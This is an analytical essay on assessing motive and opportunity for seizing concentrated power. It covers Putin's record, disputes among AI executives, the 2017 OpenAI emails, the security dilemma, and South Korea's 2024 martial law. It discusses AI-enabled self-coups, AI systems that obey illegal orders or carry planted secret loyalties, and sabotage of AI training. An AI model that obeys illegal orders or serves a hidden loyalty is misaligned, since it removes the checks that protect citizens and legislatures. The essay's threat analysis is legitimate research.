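Office can also change people. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had volunteers decide how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. In an experiment with 478 people, those with more followers and more discretion were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In a second experiment, people who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't stop them from behaving worse over time. Short laboratory experiments can't show how much years in power would change a head of state, but these results are a good reason to date every judgement of motive and to give recent conduct more weight than a candidate's early career.

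### Vladimir Putin's record

Putin became acting president of Russia at the end of 1999 and won elections in 2000 and 2004. The constitution allowed only two consecutive terms. He said repeatedly that he would not change it to stay in office, and he left the presidency on time in 2008.

Leaving office is among the strongest evidence of restraint because it usually means giving up power, but Putin gave up little when he left the presidency in 2008. He became prime minister under his chosen successor, Dmitry Medvedev, and returned as president in 2012 for a term lengthened from four years to six. Suppose an analyst in 2008 had put the chance that Putin wanted unchecked rule at 20 per cent. If half of the leaders who want unchecked rule would make such a swap, and 95 per cent of those who don't, the estimate should have fallen only to about 12 per cent. If he had retired and left power to an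 independent successor, which perhaps 5 per cent of leaders who want unchecked rule would do, it should have fallen to about 1 per cent.

In January 2020 Putin said that a return to the Soviet practice of leaders staying in power until they died would be worrying. Two months later he backed an amendment that disregarded his previous terms and could keep him in office until 2036. He argued that without it officials would spend their time looking for a successor instead of working. Leaders in their last term do have that problem, and the amendment only gave him the option to run again, which he used in 2024.

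The amendment is strong evidence that Putin wanted to keep the office. Other steps taken under him suggest that he also wanted fewer checks on his power. In 2004 he ended direct elections for regional governors, who until then had their own voters. In 2018 his most prominent opponent, Alexei Navalny, couldn't run against him because of an embezzlement conviction that Navalny called political. The government had an official reason each time, and any one of these steps might have an innocent explanation, but a leader content with checks would be unlikely to take all of them. The record doesn't show whether Putin wanted this in 2000 or came to want it in office.

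### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Most of the public evidence about the motives of AI company leaders is still words rather than conduct. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

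Rule by AI differs from rule by a person, but a company that trained the AI governing a country might end up governing through it. The allegation is therefore relevant to motive, even though Mills did not report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to rule.

She quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he told the *New York Times* that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones "we really want to turn over" to AI. That month he also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans, and he described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources. He had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated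 human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. He pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed the remarks that seemed to contradict his denial.

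His distinction fits some of those remarks better than others. Letting AI make a life-critical decision could mean letting it drive a car, and the remark about research was a prediction. An economy in which AI distributes resources is much closer to government, but he offered it as one possibility. He also said the distribution could follow human values.

Neither the allegation nor the denial should change an estimate of personal ambition much. A hypothetical chief executive might have a 5 per cent chance of wanting unchecked rule. If unnamed employees would make such an allegation at 60 per cent of companies whose leaders want this and at 40 per cent of the others, the allegation raises the estimate to about 7 per cent. Nearly every chief executive would deny the charge whether or not it was true, especially a week after the company's stock market debut, so the denial leaves that estimate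 almost unchanged.

Statements from Anthropic's rivals committed them to just as little. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. His objection is fair, and it also applies to his own post.

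Conduct is slightly better evidence. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms cost it a lot of business, so it is good evidence that the company will give up business to keep limits on how others use its models. The refusal is consistent with both a sincere belief in those limits and a wish to keep control of a project. It reveals much less about whether Amodei would accept limits on himself. He said on 25 November that it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but, as The Straits Times pointed out, he didn't say where to draw the line. If he, Altman or Wang agreed to a specific line that outsiders could enforce, that would be better evidence than anything they said that month.

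### The analyst's own side

Althaus and Baumann point out that people see malevolence more readily in their political opponents than in their allies. Winston Churchill, a famous judge of character, made this kind of mistake about Stalin. He pitied Chamberlain for trusting Hitler, but added that he didn't think he was wrong about Stalin.

In a calculation like the ones above, partisanship mostly enters through the likelihoods. Suppose a president dismisses an inspector general. Two analysts agree on every fact, do the arithmetic correctly, and start with the same 5 per cent probability that he wants unchecked rule. One voted against him and thinks a leader who wants unchecked rule is twenty times as likely as any other to do this, so ends at 51 per cent. The other voted for him and thinks such a leader is only twice as likely to do it, so ends at under 10 per cent.

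It helps to set the ratio before knowing whose conduct it is. A colleague can remove the names, parties and countries from a list of actions and give it to people with opposing politics. If their ratios differ by a factor of ten, the ranking should show both results, because an average would hide the disagreement. Analysts can also find a similar action by a leader they admire and check how they judged it at the time.

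Published judgements of motive should describe conduct and leave out diagnoses. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could misuse a test for malevolence to brand its opponents as psychopaths. A dated list of the checks on power that a leader removed is harder to misuse, because readers can verify each entry.

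## Judging motive: seizing power to stop a rival or to do good

Someone who doesn't want to rule without checks may still seize power because they think the alternative is worse. They may expect a rival to seize it if they don't. They may be in a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other side less safe. Or they may believe everyone would be better off with them in charge. An analyst who looks only for ambition will score such people too low on motive.

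The analyst should record these reasons separately because different things would remove them. Good evidence that a rival is harmless should stop someone who only fears that rival. In a security dilemma, both sides need reassurance, since each is reacting to the other. Reassurance won't stop someone who believes they would rule benevolently, because their reason for seizing power doesn't depend on a rival.

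### When seizing power looks better than waiting

Suppose a leader values a future of shared power at 1, their own rule at 0.8, and both a rival's rule and a failed attempt to seize power at 0. This leader would rather share power than hold all of it.

If an attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Waiting is worth 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the rival takes over. Trying to seize power is therefore the better choice when *q* is above 44 per cent, so the leader might act even if they thought the rival would probably not take over.

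The 44 per cent is the chance that the rival both tries to seize power and succeeds. If the rival's attempts also succeed 70 per cent of the time, and failed ones leave shared power intact, the leader should wait unless the rival has more than a 63 per cent chance of trying. A frightened leader could easily mistake the 44 per cent for the threshold on trying and act too soon.

The threshold also depends heavily on the other numbers.

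| Leader's beliefs | Value of seizing power | Leader acts if the rival's chance of taking over is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.56 | 44% |
| Own rule is worth only 0.5 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Own attempt has only a 35% chance of success | 0.28 | 72% |
| Own rule is as good as shared power | 0.70 | 30% |
| Own rule is worth 1.5 | 1.05 | No rival needed |

The last row describes someone who believes they would rule benevolently. With a 70 per cent chance of success, anyone who values their own rule at more than about 1.43 will prefer to seize power even if nobody else would try.

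Verification can change a leader's decision without changing anyone's character. Suppose the leader in the original example puts the rival's chance at 50 per cent and is ready to act. Both sides then admit inspectors, who would detect and stop 80 per cent of attempts. The rival's chance falls to 10 per cent, so waiting is worth 0.9 and the leader waits. Waiting would be better even if the rival were certain to try, as long as the inspectors would stop more than 56 per cent of attempts.

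Trust can have the same effect. If years of honest dealing have lowered the leader's estimate from 50 to 30 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7. But a single alarming report could raise the estimate again, and without inspectors the leader may have no quick way to check the report.

### How two cautious leaders can frighten each other

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). He explains that states have no authority above them to protect them, and that the policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article, describes his "spiral model", in which states that want only security can still end up competing.

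Suppose the leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival wants to rule and will take over regardless, and an 80 per cent chance that the rival would act only out of fear. If half of fearful rivals would act, and attempts always succeeded, the chance of a takeover would be 20 + 40 = 60 per cent. It would exceed 44 per cent if more than three in ten fearful rivals would act. The rival can make the same calculation about the leader. Each may then buy more computing power or hire more guards for protection, which the other may see as preparation for an attack.

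Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when each side expects the other to cooperate, and when defence is easier than attack. Cooperation is also more likely when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, as a fortress looks different from a bomber.

AI meets the last two conditions poorly. A data centre that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a hacking model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also judge in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on power and water systems. If they are right, two AI projects that only want to be safe will have more trouble reassuring each other than two countries building fortresses would.

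### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

The best documentary evidence of such fears among AI leaders comes from OpenAI's early years, when its founders worried about Google's DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. In 2016 Elon Musk, a co-founder and OpenAI's main funder, wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

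By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they negotiated over turning the nonprofit into a business or adding one to it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their messages. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen, and added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

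Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected on 20 September. They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work). They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They worried that he would keep absolute control as AGI came closer, "despite current intent to the contrary".

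In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman said they didn't understand why Sam Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the problem of control sooner.

OpenAI chose which messages to publish while Musk was suing it, and it redacted parts of them. But the email also criticises Altman and its own writers, which makes it more credible than if it had attacked only Musk. It is good evidence that sincere people can fear a dictatorship by a rival and then fear one another for the same reason. Since the negotiation was about a company with a few dozen staff, the email is only weak evidence that any of them wanted to rule a country.

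### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified that the founders hadn't wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". When they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said perhaps it should pass to his children, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

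Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) adds that, by Altman's account, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't commit to that in a contract. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman doubted the promise because he had seen how rarely start-up leaders give up power. The refusal matters more than the promise, because someone who meant to step back would have lost little by signing. But the account comes from Musk's opponent in court, and the main funder of a risky venture might refuse such a contract for ordinary business reasons.

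Other witnesses linked Musk's view of safety to his fear of a rival. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, recalled a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk announced he was leaving. Achiam thought Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. Brockman testified that Musk told the staff there was no point in the "sheep" dictating safety if the "wolves" did not. Neither witness was neutral, since KTVU's *Live updates* also records that Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion.

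Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) note in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that each side accused the other of seeking control. In his diary, which Musk's lawyers read to the jury, Brockman called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and mentioned that he might make a billion dollars. Helen Toner, a former director, said Altman's resistance to board oversight was one reason the board dismissed him in 2023. Altman, who returned within days, denied trying to deceive the board.

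The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The court therefore never decided who had been trying to control OpenAI, so an analyst shouldn't treat the verdict as clearing anyone of that charge. Musk said he would appeal.

### Arguments for national supremacy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument about countries. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China does. He compares the advantage it would bring to the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. Better technology let the coalition defeat Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people in the war, while Iraq lost tens of thousands.

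Aschenbrenner doesn't think a treaty could prevent the race. Cold War treaties left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country gained little by cheating and building a few more. But a country that cheated on an AI treaty could win outright if a lead of a few months were decisive. He would rather the United States had a lead of about two years, so that it could pause for six months to make its systems safe. Once American victory was clear, the United States could offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI.

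Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a more moderate case. The company wants democracies to have a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, mainly by denying Chinese developers American chips and preventing them from copying American models. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and discourage governments from regulating them. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best if the United States were well ahead. As evidence that it matters who leads, it says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

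Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence but doesn't make its argument wrong. The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 also leave out two important possibilities. China might sabotage American projects to stop the American lead from growing, and an American leader might use that lead against Americans.

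Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic proposes that one person should rule. Aschenbrenner says he values democracy partly because he doesn't know which values are right. But the more decisive a country's lead in AI, the more power goes to whoever controls its leading AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues warn in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that a democracy that won the race might not remain stable, because the people controlling its AI could stage a "snap coup" or ignore the usual checks.

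### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a bid for supremacy to provoke an attack. They point out that a rival has reason to fear an AI project whether it succeeds or its builders lose control of it. The rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

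If the threat of sabotage halves the leader's chance of success in the original example to 35 per cent, the leader should wait unless the rival's chance of taking over is above 72 per cent. Sabotage also gives a state that fears a rival a way to stop it without seizing power itself, but a chief executive who fears their own government has no lawful equivalent.

Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is building and believes that the other would act. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying and sabotage are relatively easy, but a project that improves its models through better algorithms would be harder to notice than one that builds a huge data centre. A state might also mistake a commercial AI service for a bid to dominate and attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could report whether a site was breaking the rules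 without revealing its secrets.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about what a rival does while it is falling behind. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it knows it can't win, but they expect it to act before then, while it can still do damage. His own account gives their view some support, since he says the incentives to strike first will initially be "tremendous".

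### The case for seizing power

Suppose a leader has strong evidence that a rival will take over within weeks and then murder millions of people, and that no court, legislature or ally can act in time. Keeping to the rules wouldn't preserve shared power, which is about to end anyway, so the only choice left is who will rule. Most people would accept a temporary seizure of power in such a case, much as they accept emergency powers in a war.

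A believer in benevolent rule can also point to problems that shared power handles badly. Rival governments have struggled to limit carbon emissions, and they may do no better at limiting engineered diseases or unsafe AI. A single ruler could impose one safety standard and end the race. 80,000 Hours considers concentrated power one of the world's most pressing problems, but one of the main arguments it lists against working on the problem is that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI.

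These arguments depend on the leader being right about the rival, about the lack of alternatives and about themselves. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and it has not fought a nuclear war with either country. Aschenbrenner would reply that the world survived the Cold War partly by luck. That is true, but a preventive war would certainly have caused mass death, while the danger it was meant to prevent might never have materialised.

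### Why sincere people would seize power too often

People are poor judges of how good their own rule would be. In the original example, the leader valued their own rule at 0.8. If its true value is 0.3, the attempt is worth only 0.21, and the leader should wait unless the rival's chance of taking over is above 79 per cent. With several candidates, the one who acts will often be the one who made the biggest mistake. If each of ten leaders independently has a 10 per cent chance of badly overrating their own rule, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does.

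Planning to seize power can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step such as using advanced AI to shut down everyone else's AI projects. He argued that a company planning one gives outsiders good reason to distrust it and race against it, which makes cooperation on safety harder. He preferred that many institutions work together towards a safe outcome. A supporter of pivotal acts could answer that those institutions may be too slow. But a secret plan can leak years before anyone can carry it out, so it may cause distrust long before it brings any benefit.

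A regime may also outlast the good intentions of the person who founded it. Suppose a benevolent ruler governs for 20 years at a value of 0.8, and unelected successors govern for the next 80 at an average of 0.2. The century then averages 0.32, and the threshold for seizing power rises from 44 to about 78 per cent. The founders raised the same problem on a smaller scale when they asked Musk what would happen when he died.

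### Scoring a sincere defensive motive

A candidate's sincerity is a weak reason to lower their score, because it mainly affects how much harm a seizure would do, not how likely one is. A frightened candidate may be more likely to attempt a seizure than an ambitious one. For example, an ambitious leader might have a 5 per cent chance of trying over ten years, while a defensive leader has a 1 per cent chance if conditions stay calm and a 40 per cent chance if there is a serious scare about a rival. If the chance of such a scare is 15 per cent, the defensive leader's total chance is about 7 per cent.

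If the defensive leader's rule would do only 70 per cent as much harm, and both leaders have the same chance of success, their expected harm is almost equal. The analyst should give such a discount only for a constraint that would hold even if the leader's intentions changed, such as a date, enforceable by other armed forces, for restoring elections. A promise to step down later, like the one Altman says Musk made in 2017, is not enough.

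The harm done by a seizure also depends on how likely the rival was to take over. If the rival had a 30 per cent chance, waiting was worth 0.7, so a seizure worth 0.56 loses 0.14. If the rival was harmless, waiting was worth 1, and the same seizure loses 0.44. The analyst should use their own estimate of the rival's chance, since a frightened leader's estimate may be much too high.

The entry for a defensive candidate should name the feared rival, the event most likely to cause a scare, and whatever would reassure the candidate. If inspections cut the chance of a scare from 15 to 3 per cent, the defensive candidate's chance of making an attempt falls from about 7 to about 2 per cent, while the ambitious leader's stays at 5 per cent. If the feared rival is also on the list, the analyst should revise the two entries together, because anything that frightens one candidate into preparing will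 probably frighten the other.

Nearly everyone who seizes power claims to be acting in self-defence, so the analyst also needs to test that claim. One test is whether the candidate would accept inspections that bind both sides. A leader who only fears a rival has good reason to agree, because inspections would reduce the danger. A leader who wants to rule will usually demand inspections of the rival but find reasons to keep inspectors out of his own data centres.

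## Judging opportunity: crises, legal openings and weak checks

A candidate with the means and motive to take power may still do nothing for years, because other people would stop the attempt. Opportunity is whatever in the candidate's surroundings makes an attempt possible or easy, including other people's inability to resist it.

Opportunity is easy to confuse with means. A workable rule is to count what the candidate controls as means, and events, laws and other people's weaknesses as opportunity. A president's command of the army is means, while a court that needs four months to decide a challenge is an opportunity. Some facts involve both, as when a company's new model puts it a year ahead of everyone else. The model is means, but others' inability to detect or counter what it does is an opportunity. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's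 infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. His hacking tools are means, and a law that let him invoke those powers without proof would be an opportunity.

### Triggers, legal openings and weak checks

Triggers are events, such as a war, riots, a natural disaster or a sudden lead in AI, that change what people will accept or how fast they think they must act. They can come without warning and may pass within weeks.

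Legal openings last longer than crises. Emergency powers may have vague conditions, and it may be legally unclear whose orders a military AI system should follow when a president and a legislature disagree. Forethought also points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A law that lets officials investigate almost anyone is more dangerous when AI can prepare a case against every opposition donor than when officials can manage only a few hundred cases a year.

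Checks are weak when the people who should stop an attempt to concentrate power can't or won't. A president may have filled the courts with loyalists, legislators may not know which AI systems the government runs, or companies may have no duty to disclose the models they use internally.

### How a crisis could speed up deployment

Forethought argues that crises are dangerous partly because governments could rush AI into use during them. A government that fears defeat in war may decide that deploying badly tested military AI is less risky than falling behind. In a pandemic or a period of unrest, a head of state could use emergency powers to put AI systems into government offices with little oversight from legislators or the public. Nobody has to be planning a coup at that stage, but if the rushed systems put one person's orders above the law, they will still do so after the crisis ends.

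AI could also cause some of the crises, for example through mass job losses or sharper rivalry between countries.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on hypothetical scenarios, since no government has yet automated an army in an emergency. A crisis may also draw more attention to a government's actions. The analyst should look for rules that would still apply in an emergency, such as a requirement that emergency deployments expire after 90 days unless the legislature renews them.

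If many leaders are opportunists, as Forethought suggests, removing openings might prevent most attempts. The coup research supports this only in part. Attempts were more common during government crises, but rival armed units didn't clearly deter them. Triggers such as crises may therefore tempt people more than weak checks do. An analyst who thinks an opening would tempt a candidate can best account for this by estimating the chance of an attempt with and without it, because raising both the motive and opportunity scores would count the opening's effect twice.

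### South Korea's martial law of December 2024

Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, an English version of the judgment that removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office, sets out the limits on a South Korean president's power to declare martial law. A war or comparable emergency must already exist and require armed force. The cabinet must deliberate first, and the president must promptly notify the National Assembly, which can demand an end to martial law.

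Yoon had no such emergency. He complained that the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, had introduced 22 motions to impeach officials and was trying to cut his budget, and he suspected election fraud. He later said he had meant martial law as a warning to the public. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court rejected the idea of "warning" martial law. The court also found that Yoon had told the prime minister and nine ministers of his plan without giving them a chance to deliberate.

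He announced martial law on television shortly before 22:30 on 3 December. Military helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and at 22:46 Kim refused their first request. He refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes.

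Meanwhile the police blocked the Assembly's gates, and some lawmakers had to climb the fences. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of civilians blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers over the walls. Soldiers eventually landed in the grounds, and some broke windows and entered the main building.

Yoon then called Kwak, the special forces commander, and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out before enough of them had gathered to vote. The Korea Times (2024) reports that Kwak halted his troops after field commanders said they couldn't proceed. The Capital Defense Command had sent about 200 soldiers, but The Korea Times reports that about 40 reached the grounds and none entered the main building.

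At 01:02 all 190 Assembly members present, out of 300, voted to demand an end to martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after Yoon had declared it. The vote depended on others to carry it out, and I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a president had ignored the same kind of resolution in 1952.

Yoon had also sent troops to the National Election Commission. Seven military lawyers objected to an order to seize its servers, and some soldiers stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. No servers left the building, but the Constitutional Court found that troops had controlled access to it, taken staff members' phones and photographed the computer system.

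Some stories of refusal deserve suspicion, because the people who tell them had reason to fear prison. The national police chief's lawyer claimed that his client defied Yoon three times, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Acts of Defiance Against Yoon*. But the Constitutional Court found that the chief had ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, and Just Security reports that a criminal court later sentenced him to 12 years. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun became known for telling soldiers not to cross a bridge towards the Assembly. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors have since charged him with taking part in the insurrection and deny that he refused orders. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges* reports that prosecutors have evidence he told waiting units to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons.

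The evidence for the general picture is stronger than the evidence for any one of these stories. The defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. The Constitutional Court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively.

The Constitutional Court did not remove Yoon until 4 April 2025, four months after the declaration. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly for denying ministers their right to deliberate. Yoon was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Such sentences may deter future presidents, but only people who could act within hours had any chance of stopping Yoon.

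### Which refusals automation would have removed

South Korea's forces that night were human, so we can only guess what would have happened with automated ones. The outcome would have depended on whether the AI systems obeyed every order from the president or refused illegal ones.

| What people did in 2024 | AI that obeys the president | AI that refuses illegal orders |
|---|---|---|
| A colonel held up the helicopters | It clears the flight at once | It could ask the same question and wait for an answer |
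| Troops didn't drag lawmakers out | It enters and removes them | It refuses if it recognises the order as illegal |
| Soldiers stalled at the election commission | It goes straight to the servers | It refuses openly, or complies if the order seems legal |
| Military lawyers objected | Their objection has no effect unless they can block the order | It might raise the objection itself |
| Civilians blocked vehicles | Drones fly over them, and ground robots may use force | It could refuse to harm them |

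The colonel's delay alone took up about a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote. If an obedient system had cleared the flight immediately, soldiers would have arrived 40 minutes earlier, when fewer lawmakers were inside. The resolution needed 151 votes and got 190, so it would have failed if 40 of those members had been absent.

AI that refuses illegal orders might have done better than some of the people involved, such as the police who blockaded the Assembly. But legality was in dispute that night. Yoon was the lawful commander-in-chief, and the Constitutional Court took months to rule on his declaration. A soldier who isn't sure can walk slowly or miss a phone call without deciding who is right. Developers who want AI to provide the same protection would have to specify what it should do when it is unsure. For instance, they could have it take no action against a legislature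 until a court has ruled, though that rule would do harm if armed attackers had really occupied the building.

### Measuring checks in the United States and China

For a first impression of a country's checks, an analyst can use the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. It combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score fell by 0.18 in 2025, the largest fall of any country, according to V-Dem's statement on the new data. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Together, the 0.18 and 24% figures imply that the score fell from about 0.75 to about 0.57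 on a scale from 0 to 1. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) attributes the decline to the executive expanding its own power and severely weakening the checks on it.

V-Dem has long classified China as a closed autocracy, its least democratic category. The Communist Party's leaders therefore face few formal checks, and an analyst has to look for informal ones, such as rival factions.

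The scores rest largely on experts' judgements, and they describe countries rather than candidates. The decline in the American scores is a good reason to raise the president's score for opportunity, but it is much weaker evidence about the head of an AI company, who might even have less opportunity if a president with fewer checks could shut the company down faster. National indices also don't measure whether individual officers will question suspicious activity, such as whether a colonel will ask a helicopter pilot where he is going.

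### Rules on military AI and disclosure

Law on military AI leaves large gaps. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It is department policy, so a later secretary could change it without a vote in Congress. It also does little to settle what happens if the person exercising that judgement is staging a self-coup. Forethought wrote in 2025 that militaries designed their AI systems to follow instructions and left legal compliance to human operators. That arrangement stops working as a check once the systems replace the operators.

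Companies must now disclose more than when Forethought found no requirement to reveal what internal models could do. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could still omit who inside the company has unrestricted access to the models. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

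### The secret American testing framework

The US government also learns about new models through its testing framework, but has told the public very little about how the framework works. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the administration about reports that the federal testing centre had received orders to stop publishing its findings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would see the details. That month, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) released a letter requesting an unclassified explanation within 30 days and arguing that testing needed a basis in statute.

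The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind it. Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that neither Congress nor the public can oversee how the executive branch uses its say over releases. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little.

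On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself. On 8 November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

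Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But that doesn't explain withholding the participants' names or the legal basis. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the dangerous tests classified while publishing a rule that developers can use to determine whether their models qualify for review.

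Testing makes it harder for a company leader to hide a dangerous model from the government, but the secrecy makes it easier for a president to misuse the testing without Congress noticing. An analyst who recorded only "stronger government oversight" would miss the second effect. The secrecy isn't evidence that anyone plans to seize power.

### Four questions for each candidate

For each candidate, the analyst should ask who must consent to an attempt, who would know about it, and who could stop it and how quickly. The table gives starting answers, which the analyst should replace with names and procedures.

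| Candidate | Who must consent? | Who would know? | Who could stop it? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leader | Staff who control training and computing power | Colleagues who read the logs; outsiders only if someone tells them | The board, the government or a cloud supplier | Hours once they know, but discovery could take months |
| National executive | Soldiers and officials, and in some countries the cabinet | Everyone, if it is open; a few officials, if it uses classified AI | Officers, the legislature and courts | Hours for officers and legislators, often months for courts |
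| Military commander | Subordinate commanders | Other units, once forces move | Units outside the plot | Hours |
| Ruling party leader | Senior party members and security chiefs | Few people outside the leadership | Rival factions or the army | Unpredictable, because there may be no usable procedure |
| Small coalition | Every member | Whoever maintains the shared systems | Institutions that no member controls | Slowly, if each step looks legal |

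Checks inside AI companies, such as boards and access logs, need closer study than one row allows. For every candidate, the analyst should also compare how long a check takes to work with how long an attempt takes. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two models offline within hours, but the department already knew which company to order. A legislature that can overrule a president in three hours offers little protection against a secret loyalty planted in an AI system years earlier.

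The analyst should then cross out anyone the candidate could dismiss, deceive or replace with AI. If only one name remains, the candidate has a large opportunity, even if the constitution describes many checks.

### Whether openings are visible in advance

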